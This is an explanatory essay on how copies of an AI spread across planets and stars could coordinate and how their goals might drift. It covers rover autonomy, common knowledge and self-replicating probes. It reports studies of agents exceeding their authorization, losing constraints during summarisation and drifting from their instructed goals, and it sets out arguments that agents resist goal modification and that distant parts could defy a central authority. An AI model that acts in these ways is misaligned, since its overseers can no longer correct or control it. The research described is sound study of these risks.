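Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and a company can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. Copies in Tokyo and São Paulo share the same weights, so they reason in the same way, but they have separate memories. Each copy's memory consists of the text it has read and written during its current task, along with any notes it has kept. When an answer depends only on the weights, the copies don't need to coordinate, so the distance between them doesn't matter.

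Distance does matter when one copy needs to know what another has learned. Genewein and colleagues' super-collective, whose members share knowledge continuously, would need a way to combine memories. The most complete way would be to send everything each copy writes to all the others. A million copies, each writing 100 tokens per second at four bytes per token, would together produce 400 megabytes, or 3.2 gigabits, per second. Every data centre could receive the whole stream over a link like those in DeepMind's four-region run.

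The main obstacle would be reading everything the copies write. Each copy would have to read almost 100 million tokens per second from the others, a million times as many as it writes. Doubling the number of copies would double what each has to read, so the total reading would quadruple. These numbers are only illustrative, but the total grows with the square of the number of copies whatever their speed, even if they are all in the same room. This reading load, much more than the speed of light, is why a large collective will know more than any of its members.

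A method that uses fewer resources is to keep a shared store of notes that each copy can search. The store is a replicated state machine like the one in the Raft example. A copy can read the nearest version at once and risk missing something recent, or check with a majority and wait a tenth of a second or more. A slightly old version does no harm for most kinds of knowledge, such as how to repair a pump, but a promise to a customer or a claim on a scarce part would need a majority vote.

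The copies could also train on their experience and merge the resulting weights, much as DiLoCo does. At two bytes per weight, a model of 12 billion weights fills 24 gigabytes, which takes 96 seconds to send at 2 gigabits per second. A trillion weights would take almost an hour at 5 gigabits per second. The copies might merge daily, but such transfers are too slow to happen between one thought and the next. Merging may also lose some of what the copies learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares DiLoCo with *model merging*, in which engineers combine models that have learned different tasks, and examines whether techniques for reducing interference between those models would also help DiLoCo. Copies that had spent a day on very different work could interfere with each other in the same way.

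### One decision-maker or several?

An AI that thinks at roughly human speed could run a planet from one centre. It would get agreement from sites on three continents in less time than a person takes to answer a question, and the centre could move if its site failed. Machinery that has to react within a few milliseconds would need local control, but so does the human body. A reflex in the spinal cord pulls a hand back from a hot stove before the brain registers the pain, and we still consider the hand part of the person.

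The case is less clear for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. Each site could do more than a day's worth of human thinking during a single vote, so it would need enough judgement to run itself in the meantime. The sites would no longer think as one mind in any ordinary sense, though a centre could still make decisions that can wait a day and a half of subjective time, such as what each site builds and how much it may spend. Whether the sites would obey depends on their goals, but the delay would give a site with other plans more subjective time to act on them before the centre could respond.

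A network partition would be harder to handle than delay, because the cut-off sites would get no reply at all, but it need not create a second centre. If decisions require a majority of the servers, at most one side of a divided planet can go on making them for the whole. The other side has to stop or use only the powers it was given in advance. This works only while the servers follow the protocol. A site with its own power supply and factories could ignore it, and the centre would then need a way to force the site to comply, though on a single planet it could reach the site in hours.

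## Which decisions must be left to a distant part?

Suppose part of an AI is at work around a star 10 light-years from the centre, and something happens there that calls for a decision. The part can report the problem and wait for orders. Its report takes 10 years to arrive, the centre takes some time to think, and the order takes another 10 years to come back. Let L be the one-way latency, p the time the centre spends deliberating, and D the deadline, meaning how long after noticing the problem the part can still do something useful about it. The centre can make the decision only if

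2L + p ≤ D

When the deadline is shorter than that, the part must decide for itself or do nothing.

If a cloud of debris will hit the part's power station in a year, the decision about how to respond misses this condition by 19 years. A faster or cleverer centre wouldn't help, because the left side is 20 years even when p is zero. A construction plan that lasts 1,000 years meets the condition easily. The part can send home a survey of its surroundings and wait for a design, and it loses only 2% of the schedule plus the time the centre spends thinking. The centre may still delegate decisions it could make itself, such as this design, if 20 idle years would do more harm than its advice would do good.

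A thousand-year plan also contains many smaller decisions, such as which rock to mine this week or what to do about a cracked furnace. These have deadlines of hours or days, so the distant part has to make nearly all of them. The centre can keep the choice of what to build, but some urgent decisions are important enough to affect that choice too. If the part uses metal meant for the main project to save its power station, it has changed the plan without asking the centre.

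The decisions that the centre keeps are based on old information. It sees the distant star as it was 10 years ago, and its order takes another 10 years to arrive, so the information behind the order is at least 20 years old by then. An asteroid's composition will hardly have changed in that time, but a machine reported as working may have failed long before. The centre therefore has to base its orders on a forecast of conditions when they arrive. Mars rover drivers have the same problem with delays of minutes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes them as "always operating in the past", because a rover has already acted on its last instruction by the time the next one reaches it.

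### What Mars rovers decide alone

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. NASA explains that this lag makes it impossible to steer a rover by joystick. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover, compares the rover to a driver alone in a desert who gets at most one phone call a day. In practice, then, an exchange with the rover takes closer to a day than to the 25 minutes a signal needs for the round trip, and the rover has to handle anything more urgent itself.

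For 28 years, human planners have set Mars rover routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance finds its own way around obstacles between them. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover has used its self-driving system to drive or check 90% of the distance it has covered. Its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, over three Martian days.

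Longer drives were impractical for the Perseverance rover because small errors in its estimate of its position could add up to as much as 35 metres, and it might then stop early in case it was near a hazard. After each drive it sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to images from orbit and sent back the rover's location. This could take a day or more. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes how the rover took over this job in February 2026. The rover now compares the panorama with a stored map and finds its position to within 25 centimetres in about two minutes. People on Earth still choose the destination, but the rover no longer has to contact Earth on the way.

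Perseverance also manages much of its own day. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an onboard planner that reschedules tasks when one fails or ends early, and decides when to warm up the motors and when to sleep. Staff on Earth can mark some tasks as optional, to run only if there is spare energy. Over about 300 Martian days, 96% of these optional tasks ran successfully. By late September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. Curiosity, an older rover, now goes to sleep when it finishes early, according to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills*. It also picks some of the rocks it observes, but only in time slots that staff on Earth have set aside, as in a plan NASA (2025) published in August.

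People on Earth, then, choose most of a Mars rover's goals, and the rover adjusts how it pursues them. A decision can stay on Earth even when an AI makes it. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ran on Earth and used the same images as human planners. Before sending the commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The drives could wait for this planning and testing, so the planner did not need to be on Mars.

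The rovers are good evidence about how to divide up routine work, but their job is easier in one respect. A rover in doubt can nearly always stop, because its surroundings usually change little from one day to the next.

### Policies fixed in advance

Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and the rovers have to manage without new commands. Thompson (2025), a planetary scientist on the Curiosity team, wrote that the latest blackout would last from 27 December to 20 January because the Sun might scramble commands on their way. Mars Daily's *Curiosity's Nevado Sajama postcard captures Mars on the eve of conjunction* describes the plan the team sent beforehand, a quiet programme of weather checks, argon measurements and watching for dust. Perseverance's operators also became more cautious. Chien notes that only for these blackouts have they switched from the onboard planner back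 to the older system of fixed times. The centre also can't help a spacecraft that gets into trouble during a blackout. NASA (2026) had to wait until the Sun was out of the way before it tried again to contact MAVEN, a silent Mars orbiter.

A centre 10 light-years away could not afford to have its parts lie low whenever they were out of touch, because they always would be. Instead of orders, it could send a *policy*, which gives an action for every situation the part might meet. Mathematically, a policy is a function π that takes the part's history h, meaning what it started with and everything it has observed since, and returns an action:

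a = π(h)

The policy might include "if debris is coming, move the power station" and "if metal runs short, finish the antenna first". The part can respond to a one-year threat at once and still do what the centre decided. The centre can also send a better policy later. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) suggests transmitting an updated AI to a probe that has already reached its star.

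Fifty yes-or-no observations can combine in more than a million billion ways, so nobody could write the policy out as a list. It has to be a program that works out a response, and the program may do badly in a case that its makers never imagined. Hein and Baxter express this with a score that adds up a probe's expected success at each goal in each environment, weighted by how likely each is. For a probe with a predefined set of actions, they put the score close to zero when its surroundings stop resembling the solar system. Their formula restates that assumption but doesn't prove it, and in 2018 they had in mind narrow systems trained for particular tasks. A more general AI should cope with more surprises, but it would do so by making judgements that the centre had not made in advance.

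A policy can end with a rule for situations it doesn't cover. On Mars, the usual rule is to stop and ask for instructions. At 10 light-years, a reply takes at least 20 years, so this rule is useless against a surprise that does its damage in a year. To handle such surprises, the centre has to send an agent with goals and let it work out what to do. Whether the agent would keep those goals is a separate problem.

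### Copies that predict each other

Distant parts may also need their actions to fit together. Suppose two copies of an AI are 10 light-years apart. Either could settle a third star, but it would be a waste for both to go. If they run the same deterministic program, each can predict the other by working out what the program would do in the other's place. Both have the same star map, so a rule such as "the nearer copy goes" divides the work without any messages. The proposal to send copies aboard colony ships relies on the same idea.

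This works only for decisions that depend on what both copies know. Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) bases its analysis of computer networks on the fact that a machine can act only on its own history. A knows the program π, but B's action is π(h), where h is B's history, which includes events A hasn't heard about. Suppose B is nearer to the third star but has just lost its shipyard in an accident. B stays home and A assumes B has gone, so the star remains empty, and A learns of the mistake 10 years later.

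The copies could avoid some of these mistakes by basing any decision that has to match only on reports they both have. Each could then still predict the other, but would have to ignore the last 10 years of local events when making such a decision. They would also need to be sure that the reports had arrived, which is surprisingly hard.

### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s through a story about two generals whose divisions are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may be captured on the way.

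General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation got through, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A confirms the confirmation, and so on. Even if every message arrives, the generals never reach a point where both can attack.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack:

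1. With no messages, B has not heard of the plan, so there can be no joint attack.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but that k + 1 are.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost.
4. The generals always attack together, so the other general must also attack even if the last message is lost.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

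What the generals lack is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone knows the fact φ, then common knowledge of φ is the infinite conjunction

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and …

Each message that arrives adds at most one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, and that messages can't create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, so relaxing the timing doesn't help.

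The theorem rules out coordinated action between distant parts of an AI only under strict assumptions. It assumes that at any moment all further messages might fail to arrive, and that a general who hears nothing must consider that none of his own messages may have got through. It also assumes that the generals have no plan to attack unless a message arrives, and that they insist on certainty. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make coordination possible.

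Distance alone does not prevent common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the example of two robots whose messages always arrive, but either at once or after a delay of ε seconds. If the messages don't state when they were sent, each further level of knowledge (one robot knowing that the other knows, and so on) takes another ε seconds, so the robots never reach common knowledge. They do reach it after ε seconds if the delay is always exactly ε, or if the delay varies up to ε but they share a clock and the message states when it was sent. Light takes a very predictable time to cross 10 light-years, so two parts of an AI that far apart could in principle have common knowledge of an order 10 years after one sends it. The obstacle between stars would be doubt about whether the receiver was still working.

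Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, and Halpern and Moses show that this alone rules out new common knowledge in the full sense. But common knowledge is necessary only for actions at exactly the same instant. Most joint projects can tolerate a gap, so everyone only needs to learn of the order within a known interval. For example, the servers in the Raft protocol carry out each command at slightly different times without harm.

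Two probes that leave home with instructions to switch on their lasers in the year 5000 can act together without exchanging messages, as long as their clocks agree. But if their messages are unreliable, they cannot call off the plan and be certain that neither will act alone.

Unreliable messages are also good enough if the parts can accept a small risk. Suppose A sends the same order 10 times and then attacks on the chosen date, and B attacks if at least one copy arrives. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost, A attacks alone once in 10 billion attempts. The weak point of this estimate is independence, since a dead receiver would lose all 10 copies. B doesn't need to reply, so the order needs to leave only 10 years before the date.

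### What an interstellar probe would have to decide

Present-day probes can put themselves into a safe mode when something fails, but Hein and Baxter point out that they mostly wait for orders when they meet something new. The delay rules out waiting for orders at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Hein and Baxter describe four types of probe that would each leave less of the mission to Earth than today's spacecraft do. These are design ideas that have not been tested in flight.

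| Type of probe | What people could settle before launch | What the probe would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Specific targets and measurements, based on telescope observations | How to deal with faults, coordinate its smaller probes and choose between competing tasks |
| Philosopher | Limits, such as rules against contaminating planets | What to investigate, which hypotheses to test and what to build from local material |
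| Founder | The aim of making a place where people can live | Where and how to build it, and perhaps how to raise the first children there |
| Ambassador | Rules for meeting aliens, such as doing them no harm | Whether to observe them, make contact, withdraw or even destroy itself |

Even the Explorer, the probe most like a Mars rover, could not wait for instructions from Earth when it arrived. People would have chosen its objectives, but it would have to steer itself into orbit in a double-star system and deploy its smaller probes. It would also have to manage years of course corrections and repairs on the way. Hein and Baxter give this work to the AI, but according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, their general design for a more powerful AI probe has no energy source to run the AI between stars. A simpler system would have to look after the ship by following a fixed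 policy, without being able to consult anyone.

Self-replicating probes belong to the Philosopher type. Hein and Baxter think the main task for such a probe's AI is to adapt the probe's design to whatever materials it finds. The probe could heat and press loose rock into solid parts, which works with many kinds of rock but may produce weaker parts. High-purity metals perform better but need specialized processes that may not suit the local ore. The probe would have to make this choice at every new star, so the centre can't settle the design of the probe's descendants in advance. One program that Hein and Baxter consider for the job could rewrite any of its own code, including the part that defines its goals, and they leave open how to make that safe.

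The Ambassador depends most on a policy fixed in advance. Hein and Baxter suggest that people debate and agree on a protocol before launch for weighing the benefits of contact against the danger of revealing Earth's location. The probe might hide the direction it came from. But the protocol would have to anticipate the behaviour of beings that only the probe would have met. If it decided to reveal Earth's location, people at home would find out years later, too late to take it back.

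## Why might identical copies come to pursue different goals?

If a central AI sends a copy of itself to another star, the two have the same goals at launch. Years later they may behave very differently, but that alone doesn't show that their goals have changed, because one goal can lead to different behaviour in different places, and sometimes even in the same place.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same language model, Qwen3-32B, on the same programming task. The model's settings were meant to remove randomness from its choice of words, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. At the 94th token, one run began to look for a particular piece of code, while the other began to check the source code more generally. Both were still trying to do the same job, but one then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched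 a whole directory and succeeded.

Suppose two copies of an AI are each mining metal to build an antenna. Both finish their antennas, but only one closes its mine. The other keeps digging because it has come to want metal for its own sake. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this change *intrinsification*, in which something an AI pursued as a means becomes a permanent aim. Intrinsification is one form of *goal drift*, a change over time in what an AI pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

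The difference can be written in symbols. A *utility function* U gives every outcome a score. An agent with history h chooses the action a that has the highest expected score:

a = argmax E[U | h, a]

Copies that differ only in what they know would agree again if they pooled their knowledge. If experience has changed one copy's goals, pooling knowledge won't restore agreement. From light-years away, the centre sees only the copies' actions, so a copy that has set metal aside for an emergency repair may look just like one that has begun to hoard it.

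### Learning from different experience

Two working copies of the same spam filter can classify the same message differently after a year because each has learned from different mail. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman on whether AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, makes the same point about goals. Error correction can guarantee that a computer stores its data accurately and runs its programs as written, but it can't prevent unpredictable changes that come from processing the data correctly. An AI working in the world has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of that learning may change them. A distant copy's goals could therefore change even if the copy passes every check for damaged code.

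Present-day AI agents already lose instructions in this way. When a long task produces more text than a language model can take into account at once, the agent writes a summary and discards the rest. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules appeared only at the start. On average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the agents were told to keep any constraints. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule didn't come back. The losses varied widely between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

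The agents kept the goal of building the software but lost the limits on how to build it. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because forgotten rules can't have started the cheating in the software task, which began before the first summary.

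The content of memories can also change behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures. The models gave some unsafe responses with this memory and none without it, and particular incidents could trigger the change. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents which learned from their own rewards shifted from aligned behaviour towards whatever had been rewarded, and that these strategies spread between agents. Copies that experienced different incidents, or were rewarded for different behaviour, could therefore come to behave differently.

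Identical copies would not necessarily come to pursue different goals. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents do more than they are allowed to do. Among tasks where a model overstepped at least once in four runs, it did so in about 83–86% of runs. Identical copies in the same situation thus tend to drift in the same way, and they are more likely to diverge when their situations differ. Over several weeks, a group of long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) became easier to tell apart by what they wrote on their own initiative, but hardly any easier by how they talked to each other. However, those agents ran on different models, and the measure reflected their concerns and behaviour, which can change while values stay the same.

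### Concepts that change their meaning

An agent may discover that the things its goal refers to don't exist in the form it supposed. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, after the agent's *ontology*, its model of what exists. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its stored goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

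The agent needs a way to translate its goal into the new model. If U scores states of the old model, and a function φ turns each new state into the old state or states it most resembles, then U(φ(s)) gives a score for a new state s. De Blanc tried this on a toy problem:

1. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end.
2. It learns that the corridor has five positions.
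3. A program searches for a φ, and a second function in the opposite direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.
4. The best φ matches the ends of the two corridors and treats the new middle position as about half the old second position and half the old third.
5. The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

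The answer would have been less clear if the goal had been to stand in the second position. Under the same φ, the new second position would score 1 and the new middle position about a half, although the original goal gave no partial credit. The search also started from random values and found several different solutions, so de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Two copies that did this separately might choose different translations, each with reason to think its own was right. They could avoid this by using the same random numbers and the same new model, but copies at different stars may make their discoveries in a different order. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the problem than as a solution.

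An agent could avoid ontological crises if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world and the agent might tamper with the signal. It would also give identical copies different goals, since each copy has its own signal.

### Goals that refer to "me" or "here"

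Suppose an AI's goal is "maximize the energy I control". A perfect copy has the same goal, word for word, but "I" refers to the copy. If both can reach the same star, each wants it for itself. In symbols, copy i has the utility function f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the energy that copy i controls, so every copy has the same f but applies it to a different quantity. If the goal were instead "maximize the energy that copies of this program control", neither would mind which of them got the star.

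Forethought raises the problem that computer emulations of one person's brain could end up in conflict, because people care partly about their own happiness. This conflict doesn't require the copies' values to drift, so perfect error correction would only preserve it. The copies might still trade or keep agreements, as people do, but they would not all pursue the same goal.

Identical copies can pursue different goals when the meaning of an instruction depends on who is following it or where they are. Copies told to "protect this star system" would protect different systems if they were in different places. Similarly, a probe told to "obey whoever built you" would obey the centre if the centre built it, but any probes it built would obey it instead. After a few generations, nobody would be taking orders from home, even though every probe had the original instruction.

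An AI might have no such selfish goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things value their own survival because they have to keep themselves going, and that AI, which lacks this drive, does not value survival or growth at the expense of others. This argument is more plausible for a chatbot than for a self-replicating probe, because a designer could easily write the probe's tasks, such as gathering energy and copying itself, as goals about the probe itself.

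### Building a successor

A distant part of the AI can check a copy of its software against the original, but if it designs a better mind to replace itself, it has no original to check against. If the successor gets its goals from training, as present-day language models largely do, the part that built it has to make sure that training produced the intended goals. Human developers have not solved this *alignment problem*, and each distant part would face it again whenever it built a new kind of mind.

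A small risk of changing the goal at each redesign would add up over many generations. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1%. After 37 generations, enough for self-replicating probes to outnumber the stars in the Galaxy, only about 69% of lineages would still have the original goal (0.99³⁷ ≈ 0.69). The changes would happen separately, so the other 31% might not share a goal with each other either.

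A lineage can avoid this risk by never redesigning its minds. Forethought suggests that people who want to fix their values for the long term might prefer handing over once, to an AI that mostly shares those values, to relying on many human generations that each pass them on imperfectly. However, such an AI gives up improvements that would require a new kind of mind.

### A goal left vague

Imagine that two copies of an AI leave home with the goal of preserving democracy, and each comes to govern a society in which people can duplicate themselves. One copy decides that every duplicate deserves a vote. The other decides that this would let the rich win elections by duplicating themselves, so it gives one vote to each original person. Both still want to preserve democracy, but each may regard the other as an enemy of it.

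It's hard to tell whether a copy's goals have drifted or it has responded properly to new information. Forethought argues that the distinction depends on the goal. One warning sign it gives is a judgement that depends on something the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. Copies at different stars will hear them in different orders. Forethought expects parts of an AI to be more likely to diverge, and perhaps come into conflict, if each maintains its own version of the values. A central interpreter could settle unclear cases for all of them, but only where they can wait for a ruling.

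### Would a capable agent preserve its goal?

There is a strong argument that a capable agent would resist such changes to its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his Self-Aware Systems website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The argument doesn't require the agent to be attached to its goal. As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, an agent considering a new goal still has the old one and uses it to judge the change.

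Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found the conditions it needs. Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, h₁, h₂ and so on its history at each future step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. An agent that preserves its goal maximizes the expected value of

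u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

A slightly different design would score each step with whatever utility function the agent has by then, replacing the later u₁ terms with u₂, u₃ and so on. If that agent were playing chess and found a command that made every outcome count as a perfect score, it would use the command and stop caring about chess. The first agent, which scores every step with u₁, would foresee that the command would make it play worse, and wouldn't use it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

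Even an agent that tries to preserve its goals would sometimes accept a new one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Self-Aware Systems adds that a defeated system would rather keep part of its goal than be destroyed. Both cases could arise for a distant part of an AI that has powerful neighbours and no help from the rest of the system.

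*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, rejects the argument altogether. It claims that an agent that drops its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she knows this and doesn't press it, the critic argued, she is acting irrationally while she still wants the wall to be blue. The critic seems to be right about any agent that judges the future by its present goal. But the mathematics shows that an agent can be built to judge the future in another way, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a goal will last.

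The argument also applies only to changes that an agent can foresee. Many small lessons could shift an agent's values without the agent choosing this, and it may not notice. It has good reason to guard against such shifts, and the simplest way would be to keep its goal separate from everything it learns. A chess program can learn from millions of games without changing what counts as a win, because the rules are in a separate piece of code. Forethought thinks a general AI might have a similar design, with an explicit utility function that doesn't change as the AI learns new facts and skills. Its goal might then not drift at all.

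*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that anything like human values is too complex and too implicit to write down as a utility function. A simpler goal might avoid that difficulty, but a separate goal still has to refer to the world through concepts the agent has learned, and the agent may revise those concepts. The chess program doesn't have this problem because its board never changes. Forethought grants that shifting concepts are an especially difficult case, but thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, by taking precautions such as resetting its AIs to earlier versions.

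### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in language model agents. Arike and colleagues had four models manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Each model also received news articles and emails favoring the other goal. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its instructions, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When a short prompt set profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

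In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, drifting only slightly after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which caused much less drift. The models seemed to be imitating their own earlier behaviour, though the evidence was only suggestive.

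Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They calculated drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B the money in stocks that oppose it and T the total budget. A score of 0 means perfect adherence and 1 means complete drift. Over 30 steps of pressure the newer models scored almost exactly 0. The researchers then had them take over, for 10 more steps, from an older model that had already drifted. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and another model, Qwen3-235B, carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

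This comes close to an experiment on identical copies, because the same model with the same instructions kept to its goal after one history and abandoned it after another. But the effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients, nearly all of them recovered after a similar takeover. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as it would for a vague goal. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held.

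Goal drift may also be more likely in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow, along with code comments that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the two values were swapped. Two other models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke the rule in either version. GPT-5 mini seems to have drifted from the rule towards values it acquired in training. Copies with the same training might therefore drift in the same direction, so that their goals stay more similar to each other than to their original instructions.

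These results are weak evidence about how often a much more capable AI would drift. The researchers tested goals given in prompts, which may be easier to override than goals formed in training, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The improvement between the two investment studies suggests that greater capability reduces drift, but the takeover results suggest that it doesn't eliminate it. Imitating earlier text may also be a weakness specific to language models.

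The tests are also very short. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes simulations of a vending-machine business that lasted more than 20 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, 20 million tokens take a little over two days, while a message to the nearest star takes over four years. Most runs of the capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered. Even a perfect record would leave a lot of room for doubt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs of Arike and colleagues' harder tests, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, its failure rate could still be about 1% per run.

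## Do copying errors build up in self-replicating probes?

A probe that never learned anything could still end up with a different goal if its parent copied it incorrectly. A *mutation* is a change in a probe's design or instructions that its copies inherit. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1980s about whether good engineering could prevent mutations, mostly in debates about why we see no alien probes.

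In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied to Frank Tipler's claim that aliens, if they existed, would have filled the Galaxy with probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought nobody sensible would build such virus-like machines, because probes that spread unchecked would endanger their makers and every species they met. A mutant might attack its home world or lose its designers' limit on reproduction. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* attributes to them an estimate that about 150 generations would produce about 10⁴⁷ probes and consume the entire Galaxy. Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler had, which makes a runaway probe more destructive but doesn't show how likely copying is to go wrong.

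The physicist Gregory Benford had raised the same worry a year earlier, in a letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. He wrote that no template can guarantee a faithful copy and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. He thought a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) of home. Another letter, from Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, argued that perfect self-repair would take infinite energy.

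Tipler had anticipated the objection in 1980. He accepted that a mutation could be dangerous, but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. Wiley (2011) defended this argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, saying that designers could build in restrictions so basic that a mutated probe would never start working. Wiley suggested that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. A new probe would calculate the checksum of its own program and shut down if the result was wrong. A good 256-bit checksum would miss about one random error in 10⁷⁷, though the part of the probe that compares the checksums also has to work.

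Wiley cites ordinary computer memory as evidence that engineers can control copying errors. Each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to recharge it many times a second, and it almost never gets one wrong. Wiley also compares probes with cells. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people still never get cancer. Wiley therefore puts the risk of a "cancer" among a galaxy of probes at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk, before allowing for better engineering.

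Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call this comparison incorrect, because a probe is likely to contain many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. If copying one probe were as error-prone as 100,000 cell divisions, Wiley's advantage would disappear. A mutant probe could also leave for another star, whereas a tumour dies with its host. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that the danger of mutation would not stop every civilization from building probes. Their simulation assumes that every copy is perfect, so it is not evidence either way.

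Wiley also expects a very intelligent probe to notice when one of its offspring is dangerously abnormal. This seems a weaker safeguard than a checksum, because a parent whose own goals had changed might see nothing wrong with a child that shared them. A checksum calculated before the first launch would still reveal the change.

### How many copies of the data are enough?

The simplest form of error correction is for the machine to keep several copies of every bit and, once a day, reset them all to the value most of them have. This method goes wrong only if more than half the copies of a bit fail on the same day.

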